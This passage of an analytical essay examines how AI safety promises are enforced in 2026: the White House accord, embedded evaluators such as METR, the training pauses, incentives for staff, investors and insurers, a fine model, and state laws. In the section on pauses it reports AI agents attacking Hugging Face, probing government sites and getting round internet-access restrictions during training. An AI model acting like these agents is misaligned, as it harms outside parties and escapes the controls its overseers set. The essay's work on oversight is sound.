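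The accord became easier to check in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor on time, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor saw the information that mattered.

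The White House could embarrass a company that missed a deadline, threaten its government contracts or ask Congress for a law. But developers have reason to expect patience, because a public quarrel with OpenAI or Google would also embarrass a president who says that America must win the race with China.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow how fast they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He said this did not mean halting training. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, which he thought would need government support. He also asked governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the part it could do alone, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

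Amodei thought evaluators could report incidents and check whether a company kept its other promises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

In October Anthropic began giving employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted content.

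The terms had been disputed. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine, but Anthropic still chooses them.

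OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records relevant to their tasks. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and may set its own priorities within that run.

Researchers complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything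 of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say that OpenAI refused (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening but questions how independent Goodfire's work is, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

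| Promise | Who can detect a breach | Who can punish it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pledge to pause | Mostly Anthropic's own staff | Staff and customers, by leaving | Anthropic's shareholders, including staff, through lost sales |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | The board, staff and customers | The same people, but less often, because few situations require a delay |
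| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | The White House, by complaining or withholding contracts | The companies, and a White House that wants them to succeed |
| METR's access to Anthropic | METR's six embedded employees | METR, by publishing | Anthropic, and METR if it loses its access |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four organisations, each within its own task | The assessors, by publishing within agreed limits | OpenAI, and assessors that are not invited back |

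Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. But those supervisors belong to government agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings. Embedded evaluators therefore raise the chance of detecting a breach (p in the earlier formula) without giving anyone new power to act on it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for a general agreement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. The company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, reported in *Improving our alignment and security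 efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Days later Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests.

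No court or regulator is publicly known to have ordered any of these pauses. The European Commission was only asking questions, and California did not sue OpenAI over its incidents until November. Managers may still have worried about future lawsuits, especially after their agents broke into other companies' computers. Customers are also less likely to buy an agent that might do the same to them, so shelving an unreliable model may have been good business.

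Fear of another incident best explains the timing and scope of the pauses. The companies paused soon after specific failures and stopped the kinds of work in which those failures had occurred. They had a strong interest in keeping their agents from attacking strangers, so they didn't need a binding promise to stop for a few weeks.

A developer that had suffered no incident would have less reason to stop, and a pause lasting years would cost far more than one lasting two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Still, the pauses show that competition does not make every interruption impossible, though they may have been easier because two leading rivals were having similar trouble at the same time.

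### Staff, investors and insurers

Employees could deter a company from ending a pause too early. Workers at AI companies expressed their concerns in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to when he presented his plan. Such a letter shows managers that part of their workforce cares about the issue, which matters when rivals are trying to hire the same people. But it is a weak threat unless the signatories are prepared to resign or refuse to work on a project. Managers who doubt that they are can praise the letter and carry on.

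In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to quit can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and within days it did. The board had the legal power to restrain the company, but the staff could take the company's value elsewhere. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale. Employees who own shares bear part of the financial cost of a pause, so they may be more willing to punish people who impose one than people who break a promise to pause.

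Investors usually gain from faster development. They could still punish a developer that misled them about its safety practices, particularly after a stock-market listing, when shareholders can sue over false statements that cost them money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft listing papers. Altman said in September that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given concerns about safety. A listing would give investors a reason to look for broken promises, but they would be claiming for a fall in the share price. If breaking a promise to pause raised the price, they would have no loss to claim for.

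Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents. An insurer could require outside audits as a condition of cover, or charge a developer more for ignoring its own safety policy. That works only if the developer needs the cover and the insurer understands the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that several large insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300m for emerging AI risks. A company facing claims of many billions would bear most of the loss itself. Neither the company nor its insurer could pay for a disaster large enough to destroy them both, so the threat of higher premiums is least useful against the danger that most worries people who want a pause.

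### How a fine can keep developers out

A developer invited into a voluntary scheme can join and obey, join and cheat in secret, or stay out. Fines could make the White House accord stricter, but a fine that deters members from cheating may also deter companies from joining.

Let V be the value of membership, which might include government contracts or the knowledge that rivals face the same limits. As before, C is the cost of obeying, S the penalty, p × q the chance that a cheat is caught and punished, and a the chance that a member suffers the penalty despite obeying. Let G be what a cheat gains on top of saving C, after paying to hide the breach. A member does better to obey than to cheat if

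C + G < (p × q − a) × S

A developer does better to join and obey than to stay out if

V > C + a × S

Raising the penalty helps satisfy the condition for obeying, but makes the condition for joining harder to meet if an honest member might be punished. Suppose membership is worth $3bn, obeying costs $1bn and cheating brings in another $1bn.

| Chance that a cheat is punished | Chance that an honest member is punished | Fine must exceed this to deter cheating | Fine must stay below this to attract honest members |
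|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $4.4bn | $40bn |
| 25% | 5% | $10bn | $40bn |
| 25% | 15% | $20bn | $13.3bn |

In the last case no fine works. A fine of $12bn would attract members who cheat, while one above $20bn would keep everyone out. Better inspections could solve this, because they catch more cheats and punish fewer honest members by mistake. This is a good argument for embedding evaluators before agreeing on penalties.

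Membership may also be worth more when more rivals join, as it was in the ozone treaty. If its value rises in proportion to the share of the industry that has joined, up to $3bn, and the fine is $10bn with a 5% chance of mistaken punishment, an honest developer will join only if that share is more than half. An accord without Microsoft and Amazon, or without the Chinese developers, is therefore harder to strengthen than one that covers them all.

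### State laws on published promises

American states can bind developers by law without their agreement. A promise that a company could once abandon with only some embarrassment then becomes a duty that the state can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It also prohibits misleading statements about those risks and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has taken a similar approach.

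The penalties are small for the largest companies. California's attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation, which is less than half an hour of OpenAI's sales at its 2025 rate. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The maximum penalty for all 80 incidents would be $80m, or about a day and a half of sales. An order to change how the company trains its models would matter much more, and a Californian court could enforce one because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

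The developer still largely decides what to promise. A cautious lawyer will recommend vague promises if breaking a precise one can lead to a fine. California lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why, so the law alone would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping a commitment to pause. Anthropic addresses these laws in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the goals in its newer safety roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company may well do more than the law requires, but a state will find the compliance document easier to enforce than the roadmap's more ambitious goals.

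The federal government may also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer in California can therefore hope that the federal government will protect it from the state government, much as American companies hope it will protect them from the European Union.
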